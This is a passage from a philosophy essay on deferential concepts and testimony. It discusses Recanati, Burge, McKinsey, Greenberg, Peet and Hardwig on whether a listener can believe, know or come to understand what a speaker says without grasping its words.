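Recanati explains this with examples from Hilary Putnam, which Donnellan had also discussed. We can all tell water from gin and olive oil. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that people would easily mistake for water but that has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A visitor from Earth would have to ask a chemist whether it was water, but at home he can apply the word unaided. Many people cannot apply the word "elm" unaided even at home. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, and Recanati says the same of himself. Such people have to rely on others to apply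 the word to trees they see every day.

A person who can pick out ordinary examples has what Recanati calls the basic concept. A botanist or chemist who knows what underlying properties the examples share has the scientific concept. Someone who knows only that elms are deciduous trees called "elms" has a deferential concept, whose content depends on what more competent users mean by the word. Putnam thought that a community often requires no more than this of its speakers. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards to count as knowing the word "tiger", but they can count as knowing the word "elm" without being able to tell elms from beeches.

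The words "I" and "you" show how two concepts can differ and still be about the same thing. When the doctor says "You have arthritis" and the woman says "I have arthritis", "you" and "I" refer to the same person by different rules. "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Philosophers call such a rule the word's character, and they call what it picks out on a given occasion the word's content. Recanati says the doctor's and the woman's concepts of arthritis likewise share a content, the disease, but differ in character. Her concept refers to whatever the doctor calls "arthritis". Although this rule mentions a word, her thought is about the disease and not the word "arthritis", just as it is about herself and not the word "I".

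He writes her concept as Rₓ(*s*), where *s* is a public word, *x* is a competent user of it, and R is the "deferential operator", which turns the word into a concept with the content that *s* has for *x*. In her case, *s* is "arthritis" and *x* is the doctor. To work out the content, we find the rule the doctor attaches to the word and see what that rule picks out. If the doctor were also borrowing the word, we would have to go on to whoever he got it from.

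Like Sperber, Recanati draws a comparison with quotation marks, which can make even a noise part of a correct English sentence. He needs something like this because his Interpretation Principle requires a well-formed sentence in thought to have a definite character, even if it has no definite content. A listener can think with a symbol that means "whatever the speaker means by it", but not with one that means nothing at all to him.

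We can compare Donnellan's view with Recanati's by imagining that people had used words differently. English speakers might have called beeches "elms". When Putnam wonders whether elms would survive a colder climate, he is wondering about elms, whatever people might have called them. But if his belief that elms are trees were about whatever people call "elms", it would be about beeches when applied to a situation where people called beeches "elms". Similarly, the woman would not expect doctors to cure her by changing their vocabulary. On Donnellan's reading, her belief would have been false if doctors had never used the word "arthritis", however much her joints hurt.

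A defender of Donnellan could say that she believes she has the ailment that people *actually* call "arthritis". Actual usage then fixes which ailment her belief is about, even when we imagine people using the word differently. This comes close to Recanati's view, but it still makes the word part of what she believes. A French doctor who knows no English could agree with her about her illness, which Recanati's account explains more easily.

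However, sharing the doctor's belief gives her little. She cannot conclude that her joints are inflamed, because her rule does not mention joints. Likewise, the customer who has just heard of CYP3A4 would believe what the pharmacist believes but still not know whether the juice makes his dose too strong or too weak. Sperber's account of reflective belief is therefore compatible with much of Recanati's. Both can say that the listener holds the claim through its source and cannot reason with it freely, though Recanati is more willing to say that the listener has the claim itself.

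### Learning what the word means

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield accepted that some people think in this way. A diner who knows no Czech may read a menu and say he will have "kachna" for lunch, without knowing that it means duck. He knows he doesn't understand the word. Burge's patient, by contrast, takes "arthritis" to be one of his own words and doesn't realize he is misusing it. Woodfield denied that children and language learners normally put half-understood words inside a deferential operator. Villanueva Fernández (2006), in *Ascriptions with an Attitude*, draws a related distinction between deliberate and default deference. A speaker who defers deliberately relies on someone else's knowledge of the language, and his words follow that person's rules. In default deference, he just speaks, and the rules of the language he is speaking determine what his words mean.

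Woodfield also objected that people usually learn words gradually. The woman may first learn that arthritis affects joints, then that it causes stiffness, and later that it has several forms. But a word is either inside the operator or outside it, and Woodfield wrote that quotation marks can't fade or come off bit by bit. The learner would have to switch suddenly from one mental symbol to another, and there seems to be no moment when this happens.

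Recanati granted both objections and looked for an account without the switch. He considered keeping the operator only for conscious borrowing. In other cases, the deferential meaning would apply by default whenever a thinker had no meaning of her own for a word. She could then use the same symbol throughout as she connected it to more of what she knows. But this breaks the Interpretation Principle, which requires a word to have a meaning before it can be part of a thought. Under the proposal, the word would have to be part of her thought before the default gave it a meaning.

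Recanati's final proposal was that public words are themselves concepts. When the woman picks up "arthritis", she acquires a concept whose content depends on the people she got the word from, or on the community as a whole. Learning what arthritis is connects this concept to others she has or acquires, rather than supplying a missing one. Recanati compares this to recognising an object. A person thinks of "that object I saw the other day" and "that object in front of me", realises they are the same, and the two ways of thinking merge. Similarly, someone who has only heard of elms may connect the word with "that type of tree" when a friend points one out.

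This removes the sudden switch. Recanati has no doubt that the merging can be gradual, which is what he needed to explain, but he admits that he doesn't know how to describe it. The proposal also makes concepts very easy to get. He quotes Ruth Millikan, who tells her readers that she has just given them a concept of African dormice, if they had none before, provided they gathered from the name what sorts of questions they could reasonably ask about the animals. Most people can do that with "dormice", and the woman can do it with "arthritis" if she realises that it is an illness. The customer can gather almost nothing of the kind from "CYP3A4". By Recanati's standard, the customer has a concept of the enzyme as soon as he starts to think with the name, but it is unclear whether he has one by Millikan's condition or Peacocke's requirement of minimal knowledge.

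### Where borrowing has to stop

According to Recanati's groundedness thesis, a deferential use of a word is grounded only if someone at the other end of the chain uses the word without deferring. The woman relies on her doctor, her husband relies on her, and a neighbour may rely on the husband. They can all have thoughts about arthritis because the doctor knows what it is.

Suppose a traveller mishears some shouting in a foreign market and thinks the traders are selling things called Blictris, to use Toland's word. He mentions them in a letter to his sister, who assumes he knows what they are and tells the priest. The priest puts them into a sermon, and soon the whole parish believes that Blictris are expensive. Each parishioner means by "Blictri" whatever the priest means, the priest means whatever the sister means, and she means whatever her brother means. He means whatever the traders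 meant, but they never used the word. Everyone has a rule for finding out what the word refers to, but following the rules never identifies a referent. In Recanati's terms, their concept has a character but no content. Their belief is not even a false belief about Blictris, because there is nothing for it to be about.

The parishioners cannot discover this by examining their own thoughts. To a man who knows nothing about trees, "elm" and "Blictri" may seem much alike, since he assumes that somebody knows what each word means. A careful, sincere listener can still fail to believe anything definite because of something that happened several speakers earlier.

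Woodfield rejected the thesis because people sometimes defer to others who themselves defer, in a chain with no clear end. Recanati replies that these cases involve another kind of deference. Even if every chemist relied on another chemist about the hidden nature of water, "water" would still refer to water, because ordinary people can identify it in lakes and rivers. The thesis applies only where the speaker relies on others for what his word means. This seems to answer Woodfield, but it doesn't settle what sort of user can end a chain, and so whether an AI system could.

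Holy mysteries are a harder case. If a doctrine exceeds human understanding, no priest or theologian can grasp it without relying on someone else. A believer can answer that the chain ends with God, who revealed the doctrine and understands it. An unbeliever will think the chain is more like the one for "Blictri".

### Does the patient have a concept of his own?

The reaction of Burge's patient to the doctor counts against an individualist reply, which may say that the patient never had the doctor's concept of arthritis. On this view, he had a wider concept of his own, which covers some ailments of the thigh, and he would have had the same one in the imagined community. If so, he might well have been right about his thigh, and the doctor's remark would only have shown that he had picked the wrong word. But he takes himself to have been wrong about his illness and asks what else it could be.

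The proposal also splits up beliefs that people seem to share. We say that people who think they have arthritis tend to go to the doctor. If each of them has his own concept, this remark covers many different beliefs that are merely expressed with the same word. Sawyer mentions this loss of generality as a drawback of reinterpreting what people say about beliefs. A further drawback for testimony is that a doctor could hardly ever pass on her own belief to a patient.

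Åsa Maria Wikforss, another critic of Burge, tried to avoid these problems by giving the patient the ordinary concept in *both* communities. She argued that the two communities may have different theories of one disease. The imagined community could be ours in the future, after doctors have discovered that arthritis can affect ligaments as well as joints. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulates that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The patient's neighbours may be unable to rule out that their doctors are mistaken, but Burge can, because he invented the example. Sawyer is right about the example, but Wikforss's point still matters for real conversations, where a listener who seems to misuse a word may have a better theory than the expert.

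McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, also tries to limit what the example shows. He compares the patient with Arthur, a doctor who identifies arthritis through his own research before his community has a word for it. Arthur believes that arthritis is painful, and this belief does not depend on what anyone else means. The patient's case therefore shows at most that content depends on the community when someone's grasp of a concept is inadequate.

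Burge had argued, by reversing his story of the arthritis patient, that the community's usage can determine what a patient believes even when the patient understands the word perfectly. McKinsey answers with a man who understands "arthritis" and goes to bed early on the night that rheumatologists vote to use the word for every rheumatoid ailment. Everyone else hears the news on television and adopts the new usage. It would be absurd to say that he wakes up without the concept of arthritis. This is a good objection to the idea that *all* thought depends on the community in this way, but it does not apply to a listener who depends on other people for the meaning of a word.

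McKinsey then offers another reading of what we say about Oscar. A mother may say that her baby wants to touch the hot stove, though the baby has no idea that it is hot. She identifies the object without describing how the baby thinks of it. Philosophers call this a *de re* report. McKinsey reads our report of Oscar's belief the same way, to mean "As regards arthritis, Oscar believes that he has it in his thigh." He thinks this avoids an absurdity, since Oscar surely does not believe that he has an inflammation of the joints in his thigh.

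He adds a case that he thinks Burge cannot explain. Arthur tells Oscar about his research on arthritis, and Oscar, a hypochondriac, bets that he has that condition in his thigh. It seems right to say that Oscar believes he has arthritis in his thigh, yet no word in Oscar's language expresses the concept. He can refer to the disease only as the one his friend is studying.

Burge had considered the *de re* reading and rejected it because "arthritis" seems to describe Oscar's own view: he thinks of the condition in his thigh *that it is arthritis*. McKinsey answers that this may mean only that Oscar thinks of that condition and of arthritis, and takes them to be the same. How we ordinarily report beliefs probably can't settle the dispute.

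Even on McKinsey's reading, the disease Oscar's belief is about depends on his community, because in Burge's story he uses "arthritis" to refer to whatever doctors mean by it. Recanati can accept that and also avoid the absurdity. If the content of Oscar's concept is the disease rather than its definition, Oscar can believe he has the disease in his thigh without thinking of joints. The two accounts then differ mostly over whether this counts as having a concept.

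### Thinkers who defer to nobody

So far, the listener has had someone to defer to. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, regards deference as a red herring. He criticizes theories of content, which try to explain what makes a thought involve one concept and not another. He says the leading theories fit people who fully grasp their concepts, and theorists then account for everyone else by adding that they defer to people who have that full grasp.

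Greenberg gives examples of people who do not seem to defer to others. Before most judges had encountered economics, a judge might have reasoned that people should take a precaution when its expected utility exceeds its cost. We find it natural to describe his thought this way, though he had probably not mastered the concept of expected utility and may not have known that anyone else used it. A woman may master a difficult concept at school and slowly forget part of it without noticing, so she sees no reason to defer to anyone. Someone may deny that an act's cruelty is any reason against doing it. He knows that others disagree and thinks they are wrong, but he still seems to have thoughts about cruelty.

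Isaac Newton is a more striking example, because he had nobody to defer to. When he developed the calculus, he needed the concept of a limit, the value that a series approaches. He had many thoughts about the limits of particular series, and they were often correct. But his best attempts to explain the concept were confused, and arguably no one else at the time fully grasped it either.

An objector can say that these descriptions are only a convenient way of talking. On this view, the judge weighed likely harm against cost, and we describe this in our own economic terms. This seems plausible for the judge, but much less so for Newton. Greenberg admits that ordinary practice cannot settle the matter, but he argues that theorists have no good reason to explain such cases away. They want to because they think deference explains incomplete understanding everywhere else, and he maintains that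 it fails to do so even where people do defer. In his view, theorists have to rethink what it is for a thought to involve a concept.

Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic Deference Versus Semantic Coordination*, explain a community's influence on its members' thoughts partly by causal and historical relations. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, deny that people must defer to experts or to their community to share content with them.

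Greenberg's example most relevant to testimony is the woman who forgets part of what she learned. The customer who thinks that enzymes act only on food might be so sure of it that she would argue with a chemist, but it still seems right to say that she has a false belief about enzymes. If so, her thought is about enzymes because of where she got the word, whether or not she would accept correction. Recanati's final account can allow for this, because it makes a word's content depend on the people the word came from and doesn't require her to do anything to defer to them. "Deferential" then describes the history of her concept more than her attitude.

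The groundedness thesis requires only that a chain of borrowing end with someone who uses the word *without deferring*, though Recanati says in one place that this person must *master* the concept. Newton deferred to nobody about limits, and he had arguably not mastered the concept. Suppose a pupil with no idea what limits are heard Newton correctly state the limit of a series. If mastery were necessary, the pupil still could not have had a single belief about limits. That is hard to accept, so it is better to require only that the last person in the chain not defer, even if his own grasp of the concept is confused.

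## Can a listener know something they do not understand?

The woman who tells her husband "I have arthritis" may believe exactly what her doctor believes, though she has no idea what arthritis is. Her belief is true, and she got it from someone who knows. To know it herself, she must also be entitled to believe it, and her belief must not be true merely by luck. Her poor grasp of the word could prevent her from meeting either condition.

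### A right to accept what is intelligible

Burge's "Content Preservation" (1993) defends the Acceptance Principle, under which a listener may accept what a speaker presents as true if he finds it intelligible and has no stronger reasons against it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains the principle with a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane, Washington. Her listener has never heard of the place and has no evidence either way about her honesty, but by Burge's principle he has a right to believe her.

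Burge calls this kind of right an entitlement. The listener can have it without being able to defend it with reasons. He has it if his ability to take in what people tell him is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions, such as those in which he learned his language. He keeps it even when he meets a habitual liar, as long as nothing suggests to him that conditions have changed.

Burge made intelligibility the condition because he thought an intelligible assertion is by its nature a sign of a rational source. In his view, only a being that has beliefs and intentions and uses reasons could express a proposition, and such a being will normally say what is true. Graham accepts the principle but doubts that reflection on the nature of reason is enough to establish it, since people's statements may be reliable only because of contingent facts about how humans live together.

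The principle requires a statement to be intelligible to the listener himself, so it is not enough for him to recognize that the speaker is talking sense. The pharmacist's customer can recognize this, because her sentence is grammatical and her colleague nods. A tourist in Budapest who speaks no Hungarian can tell as much about the station announcements, but that gives him no right to believe that the Vienna train is late.

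Burge also held that people who seem to themselves to understand something may assume that they do, unless something counts against it. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, calls this the Understanding Principle. The arthritis patient can rely on it because the word seems perfectly clear to him, but the customer can't because "CYP3A4" doesn't seem clear to him. The patient, who misunderstands a word without noticing, therefore has a right that the customer lacks, although the customer is more aware of his own ignorance. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the patient knows plenty about arthritis and his mistake would affect few of the things a doctor might tell him.

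The customer might use a deferential concept, thinking of the enzyme as whatever the pharmacist calls "CYP3A4", and so in a sense grasp the proposition she presented. But by that standard, almost any statement would be intelligible enough. The parishioners who heard the sermon about Blictris borrowed a word in the same way, and they had no proposition to accept.

It seems better to require that the listener understand the statement well enough to use it. The woman with arthritis meets this requirement if she realises that arthritis is an illness. She can then infer that she is ill, ask whether she will recover, and object if the doctor later says she is in perfect health. The customer can do almost none of this with what he has heard. The boundary between the two cases is vague, as is the word "intelligible".

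### From "what she said is true" to what she said

In *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, Graham uses Paul Grice's theory of meaning to reconstruct how a listener who trusts a speaker normally gets from her words to a belief. The listener notices that she has uttered certain words. Someone who utters them in these circumstances wants him to believe that *p*, so he infers that she does. If she is honest, she believes it herself, and if she is competent, there is a reason to believe it. So he believes that *p*. Graham doesn't suppose that people consciously work through these steps, which may be as quick and hidden as those involved in vision.

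The steps by which a listener works out what the speaker wants him to believe make up comprehension, and the later steps make up acceptance. A listener can comprehend without accepting, as when he understands that someone is telling him the cat is on the mat but doesn't believe it. The customer has the opposite problem, because he grants that the pharmacist is honest and competent but can't say what she wants him to believe.

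He might try to get there another way:

1. What the pharmacist said is true.
2. What the pharmacist said is that grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4.
3. Therefore, grapefruit juice inhibits CYP3A4.

The argument is valid, and his trust in the pharmacist supports the first premise. To use the second premise, that she said the juice inhibits CYP3A4, he has to be able to think it, and remembering and repeating her words is not enough for that. If he can't think that the juice inhibits CYP3A4, he can't think that she said so either, because the first thought is part of the second. He has only the weaker premise that she said whatever the sentence means. From this he can conclude that whatever the sentence means is true, but not that the juice inhibits CYP3A4.

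On Recanati's view, the customer could use his borrowed concept to draw the conclusion, but the conclusion still wouldn't tell him what the juice does to his dose. The dispute about concepts therefore determines whether the argument fails or succeeds without telling him anything useful, which makes little difference to him.

A listener can know that a sentence is true without knowing what it says. Suppose a notary hands a driver a sealed envelope and tells him that the sentence inside is true. The driver has every reason to trust her, so he knows that it is true. But if the sentence is "The bridge ahead has collapsed," he still doesn't know that the bridge has collapsed, and he will drive onto it. A customer who believes what a pharmacist tells him about an enzyme, but doesn't understand it, differs from the driver in that he has the sentence itself. His knowledge that it is true is still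 worth having, because if someone later teaches him what the words mean, he can learn about the enzyme without going back to the pharmacist.

A person can know what a sentence says without having the meaning of every word in mind. *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding* (Longworth 2010) quotes a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege about the word "integral". Frege thought that people who use the word are rarely conscious of everything that belongs to its sense. He thought they usually have in mind only the word and a dim knowledge that it has a sense they can recall when they wish. He compared the word to a receptacle they can carry about and open when they need the contents. The customer, unlike these people, can't bring the word's sense to mind when he needs it.

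What the customer understands also affects how much evidence he has. Graham (2021) argues in *Typing testimony* that a hearer's evidence depends partly on what he takes the speaker to mean, whether or not she asserted it. The biology student at the counter takes the pharmacist to mean that the juice blocks an enzyme, so the student has evidence that it does. The customer heard the same words but takes the pharmacist to mean only that the juice does something to something, so he has evidence only for that.

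### Must a listener know what the speaker said?

Other listeners do form a definite belief, but they may not be sure that it is what the speaker meant. In *Testimonial Knowledge Without Knowledge of What is Said*, Peet attributes to Elizabeth Fricker, Sanford Goldberg, Anna-Sara Malmgren and others the view that a listener can learn that *p* from a speaker only if he knows, or is in a position to know, that she said that *p*. Malmgren supports this view with the example of someone asking how you know it is raining. If you answer, "John said so," you seem to be giving part of your reason, and it would be a poor reason if you didn't know that John had said it.

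In a passage quoted in *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation* (Pollock, 2023), Fricker also requires that the proposition the teller means to present as true be identical to the one the audience grasps and accepts. A listener could meet this requirement by a lucky guess and still not know what the speaker said.

How a listener comes to know what someone said is in dispute. Pettit (2010), in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*, contrasts the view that we infer it from our knowledge of the language with the view that fluent speakers hear it directly. Fricker holds the second view because speech seems to come to us already interpreted. Pettit defends it on the evidence that brain damage can impair speech comprehension in much the way it impairs face recognition. If they are right, a fluent listener needs no evidence that she has the grammar and vocabulary right,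 but this doesn't extend to words she doesn't know. A customer who works out from the conversation that CYP3A4 must be something in the gut is making an inference, which needs evidence.

Longworth examines a further reason for requiring that a listener know what is said. If a listener's belief rests on his understanding, it seems the belief can be no better than the understanding, so understanding must itself be knowledge. Longworth replies that even if this is so, understanding need not be knowledge *that the speaker said that p*. It might instead be some acquaintance with the proposition, or sensitivity to the link between the words and the proposition. He is not satisfied with these alternatives either, and concludes that none of the models he considers explains how testimony passes on knowledge.

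Peet offers counterexamples. In one, a mad scientist has put a chip in the brain of Sally, a car enthusiast. The chip switches on only near fuel-efficient cars, and then only sometimes. When it is on, it makes her say "That is a fuel efficient car" unless she already intends to comment on the car. Sally is walking with Matt when she sees a fuel-efficient car. She hesitates, because he may not care about cars, and then says the sentence on a whim. The chip was on, so Matt would have heard the same words even if she had decided to keep quiet.

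Matt's belief about the car is safe, meaning he could not easily have formed it in this way and been wrong, since neither Sally nor the chip produces the sentence in front of a gas-guzzler. But he could easily have been wrong in thinking that Sally *meant* to tell him something. On the common view that a speaker says something only if she intends to, he therefore doesn't know that she said it. Peet concludes that Matt learns from Sally that the car is efficient without knowing that she said so. Peet answers the objection that the chip turns Sally into a mere instrument, like a fuel gauge, by arguing that she spoke deliberately on this occasion and took responsibility for what she said, and that the chip affects only what might have happened.

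His other case is more ordinary. Sally and Matt are detectives who know that one person has committed a series of murders. Sally phones Matt while standing over the latest victim, Frank, and says, "The murderer is clearly insane." She could mean Frank's murderer or the murderer they are investigating. Matt assumes she means the second and happens to be right, though for all he knows she meant the first. He still seems to learn from her that the murderer they are investigating is insane.

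Luck is a greater obstacle to knowledge in a case from Brian Loar's *The Semantics of Singular Terms* (1976). Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. Neither realises that he is also the man being interviewed on television. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker," meaning the man on the screen, but Jones thinks Smith means the man from the train. Jones has formed a true belief about the right person, but he has misunderstood Smith, and it seems wrong to say that he now knows what the man on the train does for a living.

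Loar was concerned with what it takes to understand a speaker, but his example also helps to explain why Peet's detective knows and Jones doesn't. If Sally had meant Frank's murderer, Matt's belief would still have been true, because both detectives know that the two descriptions fit one person. But if the programme had been about a different stockbroker, Jones would have drawn the same conclusion about the man on the train and might well have been wrong. Uncertainty about what a speaker meant threatens a listener's knowledge only when some likely reading would have given him a false belief. Davies, in *Testimonial Knowledge and Context-Sensitivity*, credits Peet with pioneering the study of that risk too.

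The same goes for unfamiliar words. A customer who guesses that CYP3A4 is the stuff that breaks down his tablets is correct, but he could as easily have guessed that it was a vitamin. His belief is true by luck, like Jones's. The woman who defers to her doctor about "arthritis" does not run this risk, because she has almost no opinion about which disease it is and her concept refers to whatever the doctor means by the word.

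Peet's examples do not show that a listener who has no idea what the words mean can gain knowledge from them. Matt grasps and believes the proposition about the car, and lacks only the knowledge that Sally meant to convey it. So Peet gives good reason to drop the requirement that listeners know what the speaker said, but his argument does not count against the weaker requirement that they grasp what they come to believe.

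Pollock raises a difficulty for Fricker's demand that what the listener understands match exactly what the speaker means. On a minimal reading, "Jill is ready" means that Jill is ready for something. Speaker and listener will nearly always share that content, but the listener learns almost nothing from it. On a richer reading, the sentence means that she is ready to parachute out of the aeroplane. This is worth knowing, but the listener has to fill it in from the context and will rarely end up with precisely the speaker's thought. Pollock argues that if knowledge from testimony requires an exact match, it is either rare or uninformative. Pollock also finds that positions in between don't strike the right balance.

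This problem concerns people who know all the words. Ordinary listeners often seem to learn something close to what the speaker meant, so philosophers should be slow to deny them knowledge because they missed her exact meaning. A customer with a rough idea of enzymes might take the pharmacist to mean that the juice stops his gut from dealing with the drug. That is vaguer than what she said, but he can know it without knowing everything she told him. It is true, her evidence supports it, and it would keep him from taking a second tablet.

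### Knowing without the evidence

The biology student understands what the pharmacist said but could not follow the studies behind it. Most people, including most scientists, are in her position with most of science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig considers someone in this position, who has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for believing that *p*. She doesn't have the expert's reasons, and without years of training she might not understand them. Hardwig argues that it is still rational for her to believe that *p*, and often more rational than trying to think the matter through on her own.

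His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived subatomic particles. None of them could have done the work alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in it. Hardwig reduces the situation to a diagram of five people:

- A knows that *m*.
- B knows that *n*.
- C knows that A knows that *m*, and knows that if *m*, then *o*.
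- D knows that B knows that *n* and that C knows that *o*, and knows that if *n* and *o*, then *p*.
- E knows that D knows that *p*.

Suppose there is no other way to find out whether *p*. Nobody in the group has all the evidence. If *p* is therefore unknown, then much scientific research can't produce knowledge, which Hardwig thinks is unacceptable. He sees two alternatives. Perhaps D and E know that *p* "vicariously", based on evidence that other people have. Or perhaps no single person knows it, and the knower is the community of all five. The second alternative lets us keep the requirement that a knower must have the evidence, but only if we accept that knowers aren't always individuals.

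It seems more attractive to say that the listener has the knowledge than that only the community does. When a doctor tells a patient that his test results are negative, the patient depends on the doctor, who depends on a laboratory, which depends on the people who developed the test. But it would be strange to tell the patient that he doesn't know the result and only belongs to a group that does, since he is the one who stops worrying and cancels his next appointment.

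Vicarious knowledge is less mysterious if testimony can itself be evidence. Reductionists will say that E's evidence for *p* is that a competent person has vouched for it. Hardwig is right that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has another sort of evidence, but people further along the chain may still have evidence. A woman who reads a thermometer has evidence about the temperature even if she can't explain why the liquid rises.

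Anti-reductionists can accept vicarious knowledge more directly. If Burge is right about entitlement, E never needed evidence of her own. "What is Transmission*?" (Greco 2015) describes a view on which some testimony relieves the hearer of burdens she would face if she had to find things out for herself. Greco's example is an accountant telling a client that the tax laws have changed. He contrasts this with a used-car salesman telling a buyer that a car has never been in an accident. The buyer can't know this without doing some work of his own, even if the salesman knows it and is telling the truth. Greco cites Hardwig among those who think we need something like this view to account for how much people know.

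Hardwig adds that someone who knows vicariously may not even fully understand what she knows, but his argument doesn't show this. His example gives strong reason to think that people can know things without having the evidence. However, D has to see that *n* and *o* together imply *p*, so she must understand all three, even if she knows little about how A and B established their parts. Only E could manage without understanding, because she doesn't have to infer anything.

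### What the listener can no longer check

A customer who can't catch the pharmacist's slips will miss contradictions too. Suppose a second pharmacist tells him that grapefruit juice *induces* CYP3A4, which means that it makes the body produce more of the enzyme. He may take this as a further fact about the juice. He would notice a conflict if she said that the juice does *not* inhibit CYP3A4, because he knows the word "not". He can also miss agreement. If she says that the juice blocks cytochrome P450 3A4, which is the enzyme's full name, he may think she is talking about something else and not realise that she has confirmed what the first pharmacist said.

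Understanding also helps people correct what they hear. A fluent listener who hears "Grapefruit juice inhabits CYP3A4" assumes that she misheard "inhibits". The customer has less reason to, because for all he knows CYP3A4 is a region of the bowel. If he remembers the sentence with "inhabits", he does not even gain the knowledge that a sentence is true, because the one he now believes to be true is false.

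Suppose the pharmacist makes 100 technical statements in a month and gets four of them wrong, and the student would spot three of the errors. She accepts the other 97 statements, of which 96, or about 99 per cent, are true. The customer accepts all 100, of which 96 per cent are true. He is being reasonable, and if he is 96 per cent confident in each statement, his confidence matches the pharmacist's record. But he can't be more accurate than the pharmacist, and he doesn't know which four statements to doubt.

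That leaves evidence about the source. Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists several kinds that a novice can use, including credentials, the agreement of other experts, signs of bias, and past success. A novice can sometimes check past success without understanding the field. A person who can't follow the astronomy behind an eclipse prediction can still see whether the sky darkens. The customer has fewer opportunities to check, because if he avoids grapefruit and stays well, he might have stayed well anyway.

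The speaker's manner is a poor substitute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think social psychology shows that people are bad at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false, though others dispute this.

Reductionists require any listener to have reasons for trusting the speaker. A listener can have such reasons without understanding what she says, though in practice he will find them harder to get. *Global* reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while *local* reductionists ask for evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Critics of the global version point out that people are far more reliable on some subjects than on others. The customer may have confirmed many times that the pharmacist is right about opening hours and prices, but that is little evidence that she is right about enzymes, and he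 can't check her record on enzymes because he wouldn't recognise a mistake. Her framed certificate is more relevant, but it is also testimony, and reductionists require a listener's reasons to rest ultimately on something other than testimony.

Anti-reductionists hold that a listener has a right to believe whatever he has no reason to doubt. The odder result is that the less he understands, the more secure his right becomes, because he will find fewer reasons for doubt. Burge avoids this by requiring that the statement be intelligible, so the customer has no default right to believe that the juice inhibits CYP3A4.

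An anti-reductionist could still say he has a default right to believe that *what the pharmacist said* is true. But she told him something about juice and an enzyme, not that her statement was true. He comes to believe her statement is true by considering whether she can be trusted, and it seems reasonable to ask what supports his trust. So even if anti-reductionists are right about listeners who understand, something like the reductionist's demand applies to listeners who don't.

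Unlike the tourist in Budapest, the customer can ask her to put it another way. If she answers that the juice stops his body from clearing the drug, so a normal dose can become too strong, he can understand that, compare it with other things he knows, and come to know it on her word.

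## Can a speaker pass on understanding by telling?

When the pharmacist explains to the customer that the juice stops his body from clearing the drug, he may see why a normal dose becomes too strong, and so why a second tablet would make things worse. He then seems to have gained some understanding from her as well as knowledge. Many philosophers deny that she could have given him that understanding just by telling him.

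Testimonial understanding pessimism is Hazlett's name for the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the way it transmits propositional knowledge, which is knowledge that something is so. Pessimists don't deny that people come to understand things by listening to others. Linda Zagzebski, quoted in Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2017), allows that "a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding" in the hope that the student will acquire it. Boyd calls this view Indirectness, on which testimony can at best lay the groundwork and the listener has to do the rest. Alison Hills, writing mainly about moral understanding, similarly says that understanding why something is so cannot be related to testimony in the same way as knowing why it is so.

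The dispute covers both understanding why something happened and understanding a whole subject, such as baseball. Optimists think testimony can transmit both kinds. Hazlett assumes that either kind requires a grasp of explanatory connections, and he doubts that they differ much. It is hard to imagine someone who understands the Comanche dominance of the Great Plains but not why or how the Comanche dominated them.

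### A house fire

Duncan Pritchard's house-fire example is the standard case for pessimism. A man understands why his house burned down. When his young son asks why, the father tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy has no idea how faulty wiring could do that. Pritchard concludes that the boy knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, and so knows why it burned down, but does not understand why.

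Hazlett objects that Pritchard mixes two methods. Pritchard relies on intuition to say that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, but on a theory to say that the boy knows why. According to the theory, knowing why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of such-and-such. If we rely on intuition for both, the boy could just as naturally say that he doesn't really *know* why the house burned down, since he can't make sense of how wiring could cause a fire. He could also say that he *understands* why it burned down, because of the wiring, but doesn't understand how the fire started. Hills maintains that "you know why p but you don't understand why p" sounds natural to most people, and Hazlett answers that it would be interesting to test this.

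Hazlett is probably right that ordinary speakers don't use "know why" and "understand why" as neatly as Pritchard's argument needs. But the example doesn't depend on these phrases, because the boy knows what caused the fire and can't see how, so he is missing something whatever we call it. The pessimist still has to show that he couldn't gain it by being told more. If his father adds that electricity heats wires, like the ones the boy has seen glowing in the toaster, and that a damaged wire inside a wooden wall can get hot enough to set the wall alight, the boy may well understand.

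Paulina Sliwa, one of the optimists, holds that understanding why is a form of knowledge. Boyd sets out a quick argument from this view. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, and testimony can give people knowledge, then testimony can give them at least some understanding. As Boyd admits, the conclusion doesn't follow, because understanding might be a kind of knowledge that testimony can't provide, as knowing what tobacco smells like may be. So even if Sliwa is right, pessimists can look for a feature of understanding that stops a speaker from passing it on.

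### Five arguments for pessimism

Pritchard thinks the feature is that understanding is an achievement. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, gives his definition: an achievement is a success due to ability, in which someone either overcomes a significant obstacle or exercises a significant level of ability. Hazlett reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
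2. Nothing that a listener gets by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. Therefore, a listener cannot get understanding by testimony.

In an example from Lackey, a tourist named Jenny arrives at the station in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. He knows the way and tells her. Jenny now knows it too, but most of the credit is his. Malfatti's *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* describes how prominent authors contrast knowledge gained in cases like this with understanding, which they consider our own accomplishment even when other people put us in a position to achieve it.

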